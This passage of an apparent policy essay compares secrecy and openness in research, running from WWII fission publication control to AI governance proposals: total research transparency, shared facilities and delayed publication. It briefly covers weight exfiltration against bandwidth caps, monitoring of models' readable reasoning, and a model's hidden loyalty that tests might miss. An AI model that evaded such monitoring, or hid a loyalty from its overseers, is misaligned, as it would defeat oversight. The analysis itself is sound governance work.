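Szilard kept trying, and in February 1940 he withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor. Fermi and a colleague then found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish this, but George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, persuaded him to keep it secret. German physicists later measured carbon's absorption incorrectly and turned to a rare form of hydrogen, but they never got enough of it. Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

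In May, Louis Turner at Princeton agreed to hold back a paper that predicted how a reactor could make the element later named plutonium. On 15 June two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of the same process, because they had not seen its connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had recently started asking journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. (The *Smyth Report* dates his proposal to April, Weart to about June.) The committee let harmless papers through and circulated sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers. Breit expected to publish these later with their original dates, so that the authors would not lose credit.

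Within a few weeks, and without any government order, the committee controlled everything American physicists published on fission. The war had changed their minds. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. Breit's task was also easier than Szilard's because scientists in Britain, France and Germany had stopped publishing on fission when the war began, so he mainly needed Americans to cooperate.

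Secrecy also hampered allies. The French physicists who escaped to England did not know the American result for carbon and considered carbon an unlikely choice, and the British adopted their view. Scientists whose papers were kept secret had to wait for recognition. APS News (2024) describes letters from the 1940s in which three leading physicists debated when to release the papers.

### What Flyorov noticed

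The Soviet nuclear physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing new papers in his field. He rightly concluded that the United States had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin urging him to restart Soviet research, according to a 1995 review in The New York Review of Books of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb. Flyorov warned that once the West had a bomb, "there will be no time to decide who was guilty" of abandoning the Soviet work.

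Flerov's letter may have had little effect. It is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*. A spy had already sent Moscow a British report in October 1941 that explained why a bomb was feasible, but Lavrentiy Beria, who oversaw Soviet intelligence, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a small project in September 1942, after he had also received information about German work. Holloway gives this account in the museum's *David Holloway's Interview*.

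Soviet physicists also learned from what others did publish. Holloway describes how two of them used a paper by Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Britain, to calculate that a bomb might need only 10 kilograms of uranium. Peierls had wondered whether he should publish it. According to the New York Review of Books article, the *Smyth Report* helped Soviet scientists after the war to choose between ways of making a bomb.

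An absence of papers is informative only if readers expected some. Suppose papers on a subject appear at random, at an average rate of ten a year. A year without any would happen by chance about once in 22,000 years, so readers would have good reason to be suspicious. If the average is one a year, a year without papers has a 37% chance and means very little. A habit of open publication therefore gives other countries some warning when researchers move to secret work, although a careful government could have them keep publishing harmless papers. The warning may also lack detail, since Flyorov could tell that a project existed but not how far it had got.

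### When openness helps and when it harms

In 2017 Bostrom asked whether more openness in AI would be good for the world. His answer depended on the time frame. In the short term, he expected publishing existing methods to be beneficial overall, because it lets more people use them at little cost.

Over the longer term, a rule requiring openness could make companies invest less in research, because competitors would copy their discoveries. It could also keep companies from duplicating each other's work. Bostrom could not say which effect would be larger. Companies would still have some reasons to do research, since competitors need time to copy an idea and talented researchers like to work where they can publish.

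He was most worried about the period just before superintelligence. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the lead. Suppose making a finished system safe takes another six months. A developer in a close race might lose its lead by doing this work, and at least one of many competitors would probably be willing to skip it. The same problem arises if safety makes a system slower. This is the danger of a small lead in the race model, and publication would make small leads more common.

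Openness would also make it less likely that one small group took all the benefits of AI. But if the last step to superintelligence were a clever idea that needed few chips, openness could help a small group, which could add that idea to everyone else's work. If computing power mattered most, openness would favour the governments and companies that already had it. Bostrom did not know which was more likely.

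He reached different conclusions about different kinds of information:

- **Scientific ideas and code:** Publishing them early does little harm, since they will probably spread anyway. Publishing them near the end may remove the chance to pause.
- **Safety methods:** Sharing them is clearly good as long as it does not reveal too much else. Outsiders may be especially useful here, because developers find it easier to fool themselves about a system's safety than about its abilities.
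- **Capabilities and forecasts:** Sharing them helps societies prepare but may speed up the race. It also shows a government when to take over a project.
- **Goals and plans:** Sharing them is generally welcome, and may build trust if rivals expect to benefit from the project's success.

Members of a shared facility could exchange all four among themselves while publishing only some of them.

A developer could start open and become secretive later, which would avoid most of the harm. But rivals would then have little reason to treat its early openness as a promise to share advanced AI, and Bostrom recognised that this promise was one of the main reasons to be open.

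### Whether defenders can use the knowledge

Shevlane and Dafoe asked more narrowly whether publishing research that people could misuse helps attackers or defenders more. They were responding to an argument over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2019 but released in stages because it feared misuse. Two master's students built and published their own version to show that the delay was pointless. Other researchers pointed to computer security, where experts who find a software flaw usually give the manufacturer time to fix it before publishing it.

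Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers, because attackers might have found it anyway, and the manufacturer can write a fix within weeks and send it to users automatically. Publication helps defenders less where defence is difficult. Some viruses have no vaccine, so instructions for making them give defenders little to work with. Similarly, a design for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bomb shelter. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks.

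Shevlane and Dafoe thought that much AI misuse would be hard to defend against because it exploits ordinary social habits. For example, criminals had already used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and people cannot easily stop recognising one another by voice. Software that detects AI output may help, but attackers can train their own systems to evade it. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant share of cases. They did not consider economic or scientific benefits, or military instability, so their conclusion does not settle what rival states should publish.

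Their framework also offers a reply to Joliot. Researchers often say that withholding a result is pointless because someone else will soon publish it. Shevlane and Dafoe want them to ask instead which rule they would like the whole field to follow. Szilard was asking physicists to think this way, but each group could see what it would lose if it withheld results and the others published.

### What outsiders can learn in 2026

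Leading AI companies now treat their best training methods as valuable secrets. They still publish safety reports, selected test results and accounts of some accidents, such as OpenAI's description of its eleven-day pause. Some companies also release their models' weights. The best of these open-weight models are Chinese and trail the best closed models by some months. The leading companies also have stronger models that they have not released.

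Anyone can measure how far an open-weight model trails a released one by testing both. Outsiders can't test unreleased models, so an American official who tests the best Chinese open-weight model learns only the minimum that Chinese developers can do. Open weights also give every government a starting point for secret work. If open-weight models trail by six months and algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, a secret team that starts from one is behind by a factor of only about 2.4.

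Even invited outsiders find it hard to learn more. Ajeya Cotra of METR described the problem in Planned Obsolescence in July 2026, after METR had questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta for a report on the risk of losing control of AI. METR had to show in advance how each question related to that risk, so it could not simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact what they had shared. For months, only a small group at METR could discuss the material, and when others were able to join, they raised many new points. A friend of Cotra's compared the process to checking a building's security by asking about unlocked doors, without having the blueprints.

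Staff at a shared facility would not have to justify each question in this way, as long as its rules let them see other teams' work. Experts outside the facility could face the same obstacles as METR, with governments doing the redacting.

### Total research transparency

The AI Futures Project wants to make almost everything public except the weights. Its *ai 2040 transparency plan* explains how this "total research transparency" would work under Plan A. Companies would train models only in special research data centres, which American and Chinese auditors would monitor. One database there would hold the weights, some training data and a few settings, and no human could look inside it. A second would hold everything else, including code, prompts and the models' written reasoning. Anyone could request information from it, and the answers would become public.

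Members of the public could also buy computing time in these data centres and run experiments on half-trained models. To protect the weights, each site would limit outgoing data to about one megabyte a second, and people would bid for a share of this capacity. Stealing a two-terabyte model at that speed would take about 23 days, even if the thief had the whole connection. The thief would also have to hide the model in data that everyone could inspect.

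The plan's main purpose is to improve decisions about AI. The AI Futures Project worries more about bad regulation than about secret projects. If only a few officials can see the research, they have to rely on experts from the companies they regulate. Publishing it would let independent scientists and competing companies look for mistakes, and give far more safety researchers access to the latest models.

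Total transparency could also make companies less eager to take risks. Many researchers would prefer AI to keep reasoning in readable text, which people can check for signs of trouble, but each company has a reason to explore less readable methods in case a competitor does so first. With total transparency, each company would see any competitor's attempt and would gain little from a discovery that others could copy at once. This argument is convincing for companies that publish everything, but a government with a covert project could read their discoveries and keep its own secret.

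### Published methods in secret projects

The AI Futures Project accepts that published algorithms would reach covert projects. It compares total transparency with two options that would keep more secret. Under "filtered transparency", researchers and auditors would work inside a secure site and publish edited reports. Under "algorithmic security", they could not leave the site or send out information. The *ai 2040 transparency plan* gives very rough guesses of how much algorithmic progress would leak in each case. Some progress would not leak even under total transparency, because it comes from large datasets that would stay secret.

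The table's last column shows what these guesses would mean for a hidden project with 1/200 of the open researchers' compute. It is based on the assumptions that algorithms improve sixfold a year, that the leaked share applies to each year's growth rate, and that the hidden team discovers nothing itself.

| Arrangement | Share of algorithmic progress that leaks | Time to reach the open researchers' starting level |
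|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 4.4 years |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 6.3 years |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 21 years |

The AI Futures Project's main answer to the problem is for governments to slow algorithmic progress, which would make the times longer if it worked. According to *additional research for plan a*, limiting compute instead, as Forethought suggests, would be easier to enforce. But it would fit less well with total transparency, because researchers would keep discovering and publishing better algorithms.

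A shared facility whose staff go home would probably leak about as much as filtered transparency would reveal. The plan predicts that researchers who regularly enter and leave a site will report most of its algorithms to their governments. By these guesses, moving from total to filtered transparency would delay a hidden project by only about two years. To delay it much longer, the facility would have to keep its staff from leaving, and their governments would then learn very little from them. Secrecy would still protect the facility's methods from outside countries and groups, but not from its own members.

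Cotra would like total transparency because it would make safety rules much easier to write and enforce, but considers it very hard to achieve. Companies would lose extremely valuable intellectual property, and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. Cotra expects outside auditing will have to substitute for it, and wants auditors to work inside the companies. Cotra has a professional interest in such auditing because METR does it, but the account of METR's difficulties is evidence of how much it can miss. The AI Futures Project also expects leading companies and large parts of the US government to object to total transparency. It warns that companies might avoid studying their models' faults if they could not hide embarrassing results.

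### Four cases compared

The two approaches would work differently in a crisis. To keep the comparison simple, suppose that under open publication, developers promise to publish everything except weights, but nobody inspects the developers. Suppose also that the shared facility is exclusive, keeps its methods secret and works with an inspectorate.

| Case | Open publication | Shared facility |
|---|---|---|
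| A state hides a cluster | Readers learn nothing directly, but may notice that some researchers have gone quiet. Any government can act on its suspicions. | Members learn of it if inspectors, spies or whistleblowers find it. They can impose agreed penalties. |
| A team finds a large efficiency gain | Everyone learns the method when the team publishes it. Anyone with enough chips can use it. | Members' staff learn of it within days or weeks. Members can lower the compute limit before outsiders know. |
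| A model gains dangerous biological skill | Everyone learns of it when the developer publishes its test results. The developer or its government can restrict the model. | Staff learn of it during training. Members can stop the run and decide whom to warn. |
| A rival bloc refuses to join | The bloc reads everything at once and may reveal nothing. It can use the methods itself. | Each side learns little about the other. Members can only bargain with the bloc or put pressure on it. |

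Open publication works least well against hidden clusters, because a state that hides its chips will not publish what it does with them. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising Plan A, report that about 99% of the compute relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare. Someone still has to check the declarations, so Plan A combines publication with inspections. Against hidden clusters, a shared facility without inspectors would do little better than publication.

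If a new method did the same work with a sixth of the compute, a training run that takes 10,000 H100 chips 290 days would take them only 48. Under open publication, owners of small clusters would learn of the method at the same time as the inspectors who enforce any compute limit. A shared facility could delay publication and warn the inspectors first, but its members might use the delay to try the method in secret, while countries outside would not know that the old limit had become too high. Neither approach would reveal a discovery made in a hidden laboratory.

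The benefit of disclosing the biological skill depends largely on what defenders could do with a warning. Health authorities might prepare treatments, and companies that sell synthetic DNA might check orders more carefully. If the model could help design a virus that nobody knew how to treat, Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning suggests that publishing details would help attackers more than defenders. A developer could announce the danger without publishing the experiment. A shared facility could act sooner, since its staff would see test results before the model was finished, but its members might prefer silence if some saw a military use for the skill.

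In 1939 Szilard argued that if the Americans stopped publishing, they would still know the French results but the French would not know theirs, so Joliot would have to stop publishing too. A bloc that published nothing would have the same advantage over a coalition that published everything. The coalition's lead would shrink, leaving it less time to spend on safety. A secretive facility would protect that lead, but the bloc would have to guess what was happening inside it and might assume the worst. Publishing safety methods is the easiest step to defend, because the coalition benefits if its rivals have fewer accidents.

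### Mixtures and what they cost

Governments could combine the two approaches, as CERN did by conducting research jointly and publishing the results. EFAI plans something similar. A facility that built frontier AI would have more reason to publish selectively.

The facility could publish its safety methods and test results but restrict its weights and the methods that make models more capable. This option follows Bostrom's advice most closely. Outsiders could use the safety methods and would know roughly what the models could do, but they could not check how the facility had trained them. The published tests might miss a model's hidden loyalty to one government, for example. Publication could also help competitors, who would learn about a model's design if a paper had to describe it to explain a safeguard, and could learn from test results which abilities are within reach. To limit selective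 reporting, members could agree on a list of tests in advance and publish every result. They would still have to decide what to do about tests for biological or cyber skills, where the details might help attackers.

Members could instead see everything themselves and publish reports that all of them had edited. Rival members could then look closely enough to check an agreement. The public would get regular news but lose the chance to find problems that the members had missed or preferred to ignore. The facility's methods would also leak through staff returning home, so this arrangement gives up most of the benefits of publication without gaining complete secrecy.

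A third option is to publish methods after a delay, as Breit intended to do with the fission papers. Researchers would eventually get credit, and others could check their work. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, a six-month delay would keep readers behind by a factor of about 2.4, a one-year delay by a factor of six, and a two-year delay by a factor of 36. A longer delay would give inspectors more time to adjust their limits. But outside scientists would be examining methods that the facility had already replaced, and a warning about a dangerous method might reach them after someone had used it.
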